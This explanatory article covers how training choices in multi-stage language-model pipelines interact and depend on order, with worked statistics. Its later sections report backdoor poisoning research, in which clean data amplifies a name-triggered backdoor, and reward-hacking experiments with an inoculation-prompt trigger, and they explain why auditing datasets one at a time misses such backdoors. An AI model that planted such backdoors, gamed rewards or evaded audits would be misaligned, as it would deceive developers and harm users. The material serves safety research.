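# Interaction Effects and Order Dependence Among Training Choices in AI Models

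## Training stages and the effect of a single choice

An interaction effect occurs when the effect of one training choice on the finished model depends on another choice. Order dependence occurs when applying the same training steps in a different order produces a different model. Both arise because developers build modern language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, in several stages and choose data and settings at each one. Developers usually test these choices one at a time, and a result from one training pipeline may not hold in another. This applies to a model's safety as much as to its skill at mathematics or programming.

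### How training changes a model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is then a product over its tokens, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, use as the common starting point for all later training methods:

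p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

Training needs a loss, a single number that grows as the model does worse on a batch of examples. When the aim is to imitate text, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the average of −log p over the tokens that really came next. A probability of 0.5 on the right token costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. In a gradient step, the training program works out the direction in which the loss L rises fastest as the parameters θ change, and moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

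θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the length of each step, and it differs a good deal between stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek on a model that reasons at length before answering, gives a rate that falls from 5×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁶ while the model learns to imitate examples, and a rate of 3×10⁻⁶ for the first stage of reinforcement learning. Each step takes its gradient at the parameters left by the previous step, so the effect of a batch depends in principle on every batch before it.

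Developers save a model's parameters at intervals during training, and they can continue training from any of these checkpoints in different ways. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six open models, describes development as a series of stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. Resuming a run faithfully can also require the optimizer's saved state, because common optimizers such as AdamW keep running averages of past gradients. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the open model OLMo 2, the researchers loaded both the parameters and the optimizer state when they resumed training.

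### The usual stages and their objectives

Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. It starts from random parameters and minimises cross-entropy on web pages, code, books and scientific papers. The resulting base model continues text fluently but is not yet generally suited to practical uses, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, and about 47 of those days were spent producing the base model.

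Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully selected dataset. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering, and included some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for later stages. Another stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens taught the model to handle long documents. The largest *K2-Horizon* model had about 1.9 trillion tokens of midtraining, including records of AI agents at work.

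Everything after that is post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses to prompts. The loss is again cross-entropy, but it typically includes only the response tokens.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to one prompt, a preferred one y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the loss for a pair is

−log σ( β [ log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻) ] )

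where p₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability, relative to the frozen copy, faster than the rejected one. Developers can also use preferences to train a separate reward model that scores responses, and then let reinforcement learning raise the score. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs.

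In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the better ones. When a program marks the answers, by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code against tests, the method goes by the name RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization, samples 16 answers to each question and gives each answer an advantage:

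advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the rest less probable. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are wrong or all 16 are right, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no signal. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, a report from the chip company Nvidia, drop such questions from the instruction-following stage of their RL.

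The same questions and the same reward can therefore teach a great deal to one checkpoint and nothing to another. Zhao and colleagues make a general distinction between SFT and ordinary DPO, which learn from text supplied from outside, and RL, which learns from text the current model generates. RL's training data therefore depend on every earlier stage.

### Real pipelines differ

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes SFT followed by RL and then on-policy distillation as the standard recipe. In on-policy distillation, the model being trained writes a response, and a teacher model's probabilities provide a score for each token. Many pipelines depart from this recipe. For example, *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that chains four RL stages, and *Limite 1B* (2026) describes one that alternates between methods. Some pipelines also merge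 models, combining the parameters of several checkpoints into one set.

| Model | Stages after the base model | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | SFT → DPO → RLVR | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | RLVR only | Ettinger and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 | SFT → RL → SFT → RL | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| ZAYA1-8B | SFT → RL on maths and puzzles → RL on 400 adaptive environments → RL on maths and code → RL on chat and instructions | Washbourne and colleagues |
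| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | SFT → RL on instructions → RL on several domains → distillation → RL on human preferences → RL on long documents → RL on code → RL on software engineering | Yang and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon 375B | RL on five separate copies → merging → SFT | *K2-Horizon* |
| K2-Horizon 0.9B | RL on maths → code → maths → code → RL on two separate copies → merging → distillation | *K2-Horizon* |
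| Limite 1B | Distillation → DPO → RL → RL → SFT → SFT → RL, with checkpoint averaging in between | *Limite 1B* |

The two K2-Horizon rows come from one team, which used different recipes for different model sizes. When the team applied RL on mathematics to a late midtraining checkpoint of the 0.9-billion-parameter model, its answers lost too much variety, so they alternated mathematics with code. For the 3.7- and 7-billion-parameter models, RL on code worked better from a checkpoint already trained on mathematics than from the midtrained one. Yang and colleagues also changed the order they had used for their previous model, and write that the best order "is not a universal constant".

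A training stage does not always start from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. The second SFT stage of *DeepSeek-R1* starts from the base model rather than from the preceding RL checkpoint, so the first RL stage affects the final model only through data. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), DeepSeek sampled answers from the RL checkpoint, filtered them, and built an SFT dataset of about 800,000 examples. Other pipelines branch, as in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), where DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each domain with SFT and then RL, and distilled the experts into one model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) adds a stage of twelve such specialists after a shared round of SFT and RL.

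Training stages with the same name can differ in size and content between models. ZAYA1-8B's SFT used 660 billion tokens, more than six times as many as Olmo 3's midtraining, and worked reasoning already made up 86% of ZAYA1-8B's midtraining mix. A stage's data and objective are therefore a better guide than its name for comparing pipelines.

### What counts as the effect of a choice

A training choice, or factor, is anything a developer can set differently in training: a data mix, an optimizer, a reward, the presence of a whole stage. Its possible settings are its levels. The effect of a choice is the difference between two models that differ in that choice alone. If Y is a score on some test, a₁ and a₀ are two levels of the choice, and c stands for all the other settings, then

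effect = Y(a₁, c) − Y(a₀, c)

The c is easy to forget because it appears on both sides and published results often mention it only in a line about the setup.

The standard way to measure an effect is a one-factor ablation, an experiment that changes or removes a single choice and holds the rest fixed. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports one on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. One arm received 500 billion tokens of midtraining, and both arms then received identical SFT. The midtraining raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 60.7 to 64.5. On the larger Nemotron 3.5 Super, 280 billion tokens raised it from 72.9 to 74.3. Holding the rest fixed here means using the same later recipe, since the two arms start SFT from different checkpoints. The arm with midtraining also had more training in total, so the gain combines the effects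 of the new data's content and its amount.

The stage at which a choice is evaluated also matters. The same team found that quick tests on the base model did not reliably predict results after post-training, and judged candidate midtraining recipes by applying the same short SFT run to each resulting model. Ettinger and colleagues also evaluated candidate midtraining mixes partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training.

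DeepSeek published scores for each main checkpoint, which allow a looser comparison of the model before and after each stage. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, RL applied straight to the base model raised accuracy from 15.6% to 77.9%. After a first round of SFT, RL raised it from 59.0% to 74.0%, and the final RL stage raised it only from 78.1% to 79.8%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which scores how often a judge prefers a model's answers, the first RL stage after SFT added 5.7 points and the final one added 25.5. The gain from RL therefore varied widely with the stage and the test. How much of that variation comes from a stage's position in the sequence can't be determined from these figures, because the final stage used additional rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model already at 78% has less room to improve.

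### Run-to-run noise

Two runs of the same recipe produce different models if their training seeds differ. The seed is the random number setting that fixes the initial parameters and the shuffling of the data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effect in small 300-million-parameter models, with five models trained for each source of randomness. The standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Either source alone gives nearly the full spread, so fixing one of them removes little noise.

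Fine-tuning can be far less stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a 7.7-point range in accuracy across three seeds of one recipe for a 35-billion-parameter model, more than any change of data or recipe in the study produced. In all three runs, 100% of the reasoning was in Greek, the target language, so the seed can change one outcome without affecting another. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), Llama-2 learned a classification task from data with 40% of the labels flipped. Performance was undamaged with one seed, fell 11% with another, and collapsed with a third.

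Measures of safety have the same problem. Emergent misalignment is when a model gives broadly harmful answers after fine-tuning on something narrow, such as insecure code. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), it appeared consistently across seeds in only 2 of 12 open models. A single run on one of the other ten could have made the fine-tuning look dangerous or safe, depending on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that harmfulness scores sometimes varied substantially among five copies of a model fine-tuned on the same dataset with different seeds, especially when the models' answers were also sampled at random.

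Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. If s is the standard deviation between seeds and d is the true effect, an 80% chance of detecting the effect at a 5% false-positive rate requires roughly 15.7 × s²/d² runs in each arm. When s is 5 points, that is about 16 runs per arm for a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 98 for a 2-point gain.

Few developers can pay to repeat large training runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that repeats with independent seeds are uncommon in pretraining comparisons at the scale of billions of parameters. Choosing better benchmarks can partly make up for this. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared benchmarks by the ratio of the spread in scores between models to the fluctuation in scores over each model's last five checkpoints. The higher the ratio, the more often rankings of small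 models matched rankings of larger ones (a correlation of 0.79).

A single run is sometimes informative, though. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests a short phase of training on artificial bracket sequences before ordinary pretraining. Over three seeds at 3 billion parameters, the baseline average varied between 54.0 and 54.5, while the gain from the extra phase stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points, so one run would have been enough to find it. But on a grammar test in the same experiment, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so one run could have given the wrong sign.

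Running more seeds makes the measurement of an effect at c more precise, but it doesn't show what the effect would be at other values of c. Suppose a developer has two base models, A and B, that differ only in their pretraining data, and adds the same safety dataset to the SFT stage of each. Model A's rate of compliance with dangerous requests falls from 30% to 10%, while model B's stays at 20%, and both results hold across ten seeds in every arm. A developer who ran the ablation only on A would keep the dataset, and one who ran it only on B would drop it, even though both had measured correctly. When does the effect of a training choice carry over to a pipeline with other choices, or with the same choices in another order, and what experiments would a developer need to find out?

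## What an interaction is, and why the scale matters

The safety dataset that worked on one base model and did nothing on the other has two effects, one for each base model. An interaction is the difference between two such effects. Measuring it takes four trained models: each base model trained with and without the dataset.

Call the choices A and B, and let each be either absent (0) or present (1). Y₁₀ is then the score of the model with A but not B, Y₁₁ the score of the model with both, and so on. The effect of A at a stated setting of B is a simple effect, and A has two of them:

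simple effect of A without B = Y₁₀ − Y₀₀

simple effect of A with B = Y₁₁ − Y₀₁

The main effect of A is their average. The interaction is the effect of A with B minus the effect of A without B:

I = (Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The formula is symmetric in A and B, so the amount by which B changes the effect of A equals the amount by which A changes the effect of B. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, the epidemiologists VanderWeele and Knol (2014) get the same quantity by subtracting the effect of each factor alone from the effect of both together. When I is zero, the combined effect is the sum of the separate effects.

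For the safety dataset, the simple effects are −20 points and 0, and the interaction is 20 points. The main effect is −10 points, which is not the effect on either base model. The main effect also depends on which base models the experiment includes. If two behaved like the first and one like the second, it would be −13.3 points.

### The same results on three scales

Suppose a model solves 10% of a set of tasks with neither of two training choices, 20% with only choice A, 30% with only choice B and 49% with both. A adds 10 percentage points without B and 19 with it, so the interaction is +9 points and each choice seems to be more effective with the other. But A alone also doubles the success rate and B alone triples it. If both ratios still applied when the choices were combined, the model would solve 60% of the tasks. It solves only 49%, so the interaction is negative on a ratio scale.

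The expected result is different again if we use the odds of success, p/(1 − p). A multiplies the odds by 2.25 and B multiplies them by 3.86. If they don't interact, together they should raise the odds from 0.111 to 0.964, which is a success rate of 49.1%.

| Scale | A alone | B alone | Expected with both | Observed | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | +10 points | +20 points | 40% | 49% | +9 points |
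| Ratio | × 2 | × 3 | 60% | 49% | × 0.82 |
| Odds | × 2.25 | × 3.86 | 49.1% | 49% | × 1.00 |

All three rows use the same formula on different functions of the score. The ratio scale applies it to log p, and the odds scale to log(p/(1 − p)). Even "the ratio scale" is ambiguous, because a developer can count failures instead of successes. The failure rates here are 90%, 80%, 70% and 51%. Multiplying the ratios predicts 62% failures with both choices, but the actual rate is 51%. So the choices help each other if one multiplies failure rates, but hinder each other if one multiplies success rates. Two safety teams can reach opposite conclusions in the same way if one reports refusals and the other reports compliance.

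In real data too, the direction of an interaction can depend on the scale. VanderWeele and Knol discuss lung cancer risks of 0.11% for people with neither smoking nor asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. The interaction is +2.99 points on the difference scale and × 0.78 on the ratio scale. Asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and by 4.7 for smokers. But removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would prevent more cancers, because it adds 3.55 points to smokers' risk and 0.56 points to non-smokers'.

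Some interaction is in fact unavoidable. If two choices combine additively, so that Y₁₁ = Y₁₀ + Y₀₁ − Y₀₀, then a little algebra gives

Y₁₀Y₀₁ − Y₁₁Y₀₀ = (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀)(Y₀₁ − Y₀₀)

The left side is zero only when the ratios multiply exactly, and the right side is zero only when A or B has no effect alone. So two choices that each have an effect alone must interact on at least one of the two scales. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that knowing an interaction exists on some scale is relatively uninteresting.

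The right scale depends on the use. A developer who wants to know how many harmful answers users will receive needs to compare differences in the rate, because halving a rate of 2% prevents 10,000 harmful answers per million prompts, while halving a rate of 0.2% prevents 1,000. In language modelling, the metric often sets the scale implicitly. Some teams report cross-entropy loss and others report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. Losses of 3.0, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.5 show no interaction, but the matching perplexities of 20.1, 16.4, 14.9 and 12.2 show one of about +0.9.

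### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

Psychologists met this problem early, because they measure memory through test scores. *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) illustrates it with a drive of 100 km. The same 10 km/h increase saves 30 minutes for a driver going 40 km/h, but about 14 minutes for one going 60 km/h. Similarly, equal gains in a model's skill may raise its benchmark score by unequal amounts, and nobody knows the shape of the curve.

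In *On interpretation of interactions*, Loftus (1978) imagined a memory test in which recall drops more under one condition than under another. He converted the same four scores into amounts of stored information, using four possible curves that relate stored information to the chance of recall. With two of the curves, the condition with the larger drop in recall also lost more information. With the third, both conditions lost the same amount, and with the fourth, the condition with the larger drop in recall lost less. All four curves were increasing, so we cannot tell from the scores alone which one is right.

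An interaction is removable if some strictly increasing function f makes it vanish, that is, if

f(Y₁₁) − f(Y₁₀) − f(Y₀₁) + f(Y₀₀) = 0

In the worked example, A raises the score from 10% to 20% without B, and from 30% to 49% with B. These two ranges don't overlap, so a new scale can stretch the lower range or squeeze the upper one until the two gains are equal. On the log-odds scale, they are almost equal.

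Now suppose that A raises the score without B and lowers it with B. This is a crossover interaction. A strictly increasing change of scale preserves the order of any two scores, so A still helps without B and harms with B, and its two effects can never be equal. This is the only kind of interaction in which the choice of scale can't affect the practical advice.

A crossover can reverse the effect of only one of the two choices. Suppose a model scores 20 with neither choice, 60 with A alone, 30 with B alone and 50 with both. A raises the score by 40 points without B and by 20 with it. B raises the score by 10 points without A but lowers it by 10 with A. A developer who compares only the two effects of A would see a smaller gain and miss that B's effect reverses.

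Crossovers seem to be uncommon, at least in psychology. Wagenmakers and colleagues reviewed a year of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found 66 statistically significant interactions between pairs of two-level factors, of which only four were crossovers. A statistically significant interaction can still depend on the choice of scale. The genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* points out that, with enough data, any nonlinear rescaling of an additive trait produces a detectable interaction. The same would hold for a benchmark with enough questions.

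In an intermediate case, one choice has no effect in one setting and some effect in the other. No strictly increasing function f removes this interaction, because the zero effect stays zero (f(Y) − f(Y) = 0) and the other effect stays nonzero. Loftus grouped this case with the crossovers, while Wagenmakers and colleagues call it "borderline nonremovable." Placing an interaction in this category requires two scores to be exactly equal, and an experiment can only show that they are close.

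### Floors and ceilings

The scale is most misleading when scores are near 0% or 100%. For example, a researcher might use three tests of different difficulty to measure two choices that each multiply the odds of solving any task by 7.4, with no interaction on the odds scale.

| Test | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Interaction in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.2% | 1.8% | 11.9% | +8.6 |
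| Medium | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 0 |
| Easy | 88.1% | 98.2% | 99.8% | −8.6 |

The choices seem to work only in combination on the hard test and seem redundant on the easy one, even though the training is the same across the rows. A finding that a data mix "only works together with" some later stage is therefore a reason to check whether the four scores are near the floor.

Extremes can also hide an interaction. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* describes this for pairs of drugs that kill cells. At the lowest doses neither drug has an effect, at the highest doses each kills nearly everything alone, and the interaction shows up mainly at doses in between. Converting to log odds stretches both ends of the scale, but this only partly solves the problem. It doesn't work for a score of exactly zero, whose log odds are infinite.

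### Interaction and effect modification

So far the developer has set both choices, but researchers often set only one and compare its effect across models that already differ. In *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification* (2009), VanderWeele uses "interaction" only for the effects of two interventions, and "effect modification" when the effect of one intervention varies across groups that nobody assigned.

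VanderWeele's example is a drug for high blood pressure that works differently in people with different hair colours. Hair colour is associated with a gene that changes the response to the drug, so hair colour modifies the drug's effect. But dyeing someone's hair would not change their response, so there is no interaction between the drug and the dye.

The reverse is possible too. VanderWeele constructs a case in which a diet drug reduces weight by 12 units if every child must exercise and by 7 if none may, so the drug and exercise interact. When the children choose for themselves whether to exercise, the drug reduces weight by 10 units both in those who do and in those who don't. The effects are equal because the children who exercise also eat more sugar, which weakens the drug exactly as much as exercise strengthens it.

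Comparisons between released models usually measure effect modification. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that emergent misalignment appeared consistently in 2 of 12 open models, which shows that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the model. The study couldn't show which feature of those two models was responsible, because models from different developers differ in data, size, architecture and post-training. Its result is enough to predict what will happen to those models, but not to decide what to change in the next one. Effect modification and interaction coincide when nothing else that affects the outcome varies with the second variable, and a developer can ensure this by training all four models from a common recipe.

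### Clean data that strengthens a backdoor

In the purest possible interaction, neither choice does anything alone. An experiment in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) comes close to this. The paper studies data poisoning, where someone plants training examples to give a model a behaviour. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. People commonly expect added clean examples to dilute the poison or leave its effect unchanged.

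The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and then asked it to continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only responses that were plain lists of integers, so these poisoned examples contained no German words. The same model produced the clean examples without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B, the students, and gave them ordinary prompts in English, such as a request for a short story. The design builds on earlier work on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though the outputs are unrelated to the trait.

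| | No clean lists | Clean lists |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoned lists | 0% German | 0% German |
| 5,000 poisoned lists | 0% German | 72% German |

The percentages are for questions from "Michael"; the rate for other names stayed at 0%. The 72% is for 100,000 clean lists, but the figure for clean lists alone comes from students trained on 30,000 lists and, in one run, a million. By the formula, the interaction is 72 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 72 points, and both main effects are 36 points. Either main effect alone would suggest that its dataset teaches German, but neither dataset does so on its own.

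Adding 100,000 examples also lengthens training, so Clarke and colleagues trained a student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, 8,210. It never answered in German. They also tried twenty times as much poisoned data with no clean data. The rate of German answers reached at most 4%, and German answers were about as common for names the student had never seen as for Michael. Removing the names from all examples brought the rate to 0% in all nine settings they tried. In the second model, Google's Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate went from 0% to 98.7%.

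The rate depends heavily on the kind of clean data. Replacing half of the clean number lists with general instructions lowered it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. Replacing all of the lists lowered it to 0%. So the student seems to need examples of the same task without the trigger, not just unrelated data.

With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate went from 0% with no poison to 58.7% at 30% poison and back to 0% at 100% poison. A second, independent set of runs also showed a rise and fall, but its rate at 30% poison was only 36.7% and its peak came at 35% poison, so the height and location of the peak are uncertain. A developer who tested only 0% and 100% poison and drew a straight line between the results would predict a rate of 0% at every share.

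Number lists are unusual training data, and the effect might have been specific to them, so Clarke and colleagues repeated the test with bird names. The poison was 600 examples in which Michael asks for a bird and the assistant gives a now-obsolete name from an 1838 book, such as "Swallow-tailed Hawk". Earlier research had found that training on such names can make some models talk like someone from the 19th century. Trained on the poison alone, Qwen3-8B did so in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples, in which other users receive names from the same book that are still current, raised the rate to 71.9%. These figures are probably too high, because the AI judge was lenient. When a person checked 220 answers it had counted, from runs with Gemma, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century persona. But leniency can't explain why the rate was so much higher for Michael than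 for users with other names, for whom it stayed at or below about 6%.

The result most relevant to safety is about reward hacking, which means gaming a task's stated criterion instead of doing the task well. Some developers train models on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt, which openly asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model won't show it when the prompt is absent. Here the inoculation prompt was the trigger, and every student saw 970 examples in total. The researchers then asked the students general questions and counted broadly harmful answers.

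| Training data | Harmful answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 4.3% |
| Clean examples only | 5.4% |
| Reward hacking only | 6.7% |
| 20% reward hacking, 80% clean | 15.7% |

Under a normal prompt, the student trained on the mixture gave 4.5% harmful answers. The mixture contained only a fifth as much reward hacking as the undiluted set, so this isn't a strict comparison of four combinations. If we treat it as one, the interaction is +7.9 points, or about a factor of 2 on the odds scale. This is a much weaker case than the German one. Both datasets seem to have small effects alone, so a change of scale could in principle remove the interaction, but that scale would have to treat a rise from 4.3% to 5.4% as equal to one from 6.7% to 15.7%. The small rise with clean data may not be real, since the researchers reported each run at its worst epoch, which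 raises the rates slightly.

Dilution still works in many cases. In another experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained students on risky financial advice, which made them misaligned on every kind of prompt. Adding 30,000 general instructions cut the rate of misaligned answers from 19–25% to 3–6%. But when the bad advice carried a trigger, the students remained misaligned on prompts containing that trigger.

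### A regression model of the effect

Clarke and colleagues propose a small statistical model to explain why clean examples would help a student learn something they don't contain. In it, y is the amount of the trait in a training response, relative to what the original model would write. Each example has up to two features that could account for y, the task (continuing a number list) and the trigger (the name Michael). The student has to learn how much of y to attribute to each.

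Write b_task for the part of the trait that the student credits to the task, and b_trig for the part that it credits to the trigger. The poisoned examples have both features and carry an amount θ of the trait. The clean examples have the task feature only, and carry none. The student minimises its squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the original model, which is the method known as ridge regression. Leaving out random noise, the quantity to minimise is

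n_p (θ − b_task − b_trig)² + q n_c b_task² + a b_task² + c b_trig²

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constant a is the penalty for crediting the task, and c is the penalty for crediting the trigger. In the model, a is assumed to be much smaller than c because a prompt for a number list is long and distinctive, while the name is a single word, so the student can change its response to the task with a much smaller adjustment than its response to the name.

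At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each b is zero. Writing r for the leftover error θ − b_task − b_trig, this gives

b_task = n_p r / (a + q n_c)

b_trig = n_p r / c

With no clean data, the credit divides in the ratio of c to a, so nearly all of it goes to the task. The student has learned to be "German" when it writes number lists, where nobody can see it, and an ordinary conversation contains no number lists. Clean examples make that explanation expensive, because each one is a number list without the trait. The credit then shifts to the name, and the name can appear in any conversation. Substituting both lines into the definition of r gives the share of the trait that ends up attached to the trigger:

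L = b_trig / θ = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

Clarke and colleagues illustrate the formula with a = 50 and c = 1,500. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L is 0.032. Increasing the poisoned examples to 100,000 leaves L at 0.032, while adding 100,000 well-matched clean examples to the original 5,000 raises it to 0.76. The formula also gives the rise and fall at a fixed total, and no benefit from unrelated data when q is 0.

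In an experiment with a small image classifier, researchers put a white patch on pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. After training on these and on correctly labelled pictures of other digits, the network classified 83.5% of *unpatched* digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had learned to predict 7 from the kind of digit and not from the patch. Adding unpatched, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data removed this error. It also raised the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%, although no poisoned picture had shown those digits.

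The regression model fails in several places, as Clarke and colleagues acknowledge. It predicts that poison alone never works in any quantity, but Gemma learned the German backdoor from poison alone, starting at around 50,000 examples and reaching 100% with 200,000. The model also does not account for batch size. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing in any of nine runs at batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, while two of three runs at 256 reached 24%. Whether clean data strengthens the poison thus depends on batch size. It also depends on the optimizer, since Gemma never answered in German when trained with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW.

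### Could a hidden threshold produce the interaction?

No strictly increasing rescaling of the German answer rate can remove the interaction in Qwen3-8B. Under any such rescaling f, adding clean lists leaves the score at f(0) without poison but raises it from f(0) to f(72) with poison.

Even so, the three measured zeros could reflect different underlying tendencies. Suppose each student has a hidden tendency to answer Michael in German, starting at 0, and switches to German once it passes 1.5. If the poison adds 1 and the clean lists add 1, the measured rates would be 0%, 0%, 0% and something high, even though the hidden effects are perfectly additive. The argument about f doesn't rule this out, because this is an extreme floor effect in which every tendency below the threshold produces the same 0% rate, and no function of the rates can recover the differences.

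Part of this objection is right. Clarke and colleagues measured how far two students' internal activity had moved in the direction that an instruction to speak German would move it. The student with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones never answered in German by the end of training, but its activity had moved 100 units in that direction for prompts from Michael and 51 for prompts from other names. So the poisoned lists had a real effect in at least one case where the measured rate was zero. Gemma's behaviour also looks like a threshold, with nothing at 15,000 poisoned lists and a steep climb after 50,000.

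But additivity also requires the clean lists to push strongly towards German. The student with 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists had moved 600 units for Michael. If the poison accounts for 100 of those, which is a high estimate because this student saw a twentieth as much of it, the clean lists would have to contribute about 500, even though they contain neither German nor the name Michael. The same student had moved only about 29 units for the other names. And a student trained on a million clean lists never answered in German, though a steady hidden push should eventually have crossed the threshold.

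The threshold is therefore probably real and makes the interaction look more absolute than it is, but it is unlikely to account for most of the interaction. The evidence is limited because there was only one student of each kind, and nobody measured the internal activity of a student with clean lists only. If clean lists alone move the response to Michael slightly towards German, the effects would still be additive on some strongly warped hidden scale. In the regression model, clean lists alone can't produce such a shift, because the penalty holds b_trig at exactly zero when no example contains the trigger.

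### Auditing datasets one at a time

Developers assemble training data from many sources, and a natural way to check it is to test each source before adding it. Rearranging the interaction formula shows what such tests can establish:

Y₁₁ = Y₀₀ + (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) + I

Training on each dataset alone measures the first three terms but gives no bound on I. In the German experiment, those three terms are zero and I is the full 72%, so both datasets would pass any test that trains on them separately. Reading the data wouldn't help either, because the poisoned examples are lists of digits.

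Testing the finished mixture measures Y₁₁ only if the test includes the trigger. An auditor who asked the German-speaking student a thousand questions without mentioning Michael would find nothing. Prompts similar to the trigger can help a little. A system prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt drew harmful answers from the reward-hacking student in 9.5% of cases, compared with 5.0% for the original model.

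Suppose an auditor finds the backdoor and then removes one dataset at a time to locate the cause. Removing the poisoned lists lowers the rate by 72 points, and so does removing the clean ones. Each dataset appears to account for the entire effect, so the two contributions sum to 144 points. No fact determines how much of the effect belongs to each dataset, but the developer should clearly discard the poisoned lists.

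Checking every combination is rarely practical. Twenty datasets form 190 pairs and about a million mixtures, and each test may need several training seeds. Factorial experiments can estimate many interactions from far fewer runs. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as templates and tags, before mixing. They haven't tested this as a defence, but the 0% rates after they deleted the names from the number lists are encouraging. The advice would matter most for pipelines like DeepSeek-V4's, which distils separate experts for each domain into one model. If one expert has an unwanted trait, its domain could act as the trigger and the other experts' outputs as the clean data.

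We don't know how often this happens by accident. All the language model results come from two small models and from poison that the researchers built on purpose. They nearly always trained the models with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. When they trained all of Gemma's parameters, all nine runs learned the German backdoor and six later lost it. The students also saw poisoned and clean examples mixed together, and training on harmful and harmless data one after the other can have different results.

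## Why changing one factor at a time can mislead

Developers run one-factor ablations either by adding a component to a plain baseline (add-one) or by removing it from the finished recipe and training again (remove-one, or leave-one-out). *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports both kinds for RL on an 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers tried changes on a baseline in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, combined the best ones into one recipe, and then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

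### Redundant and complementary components

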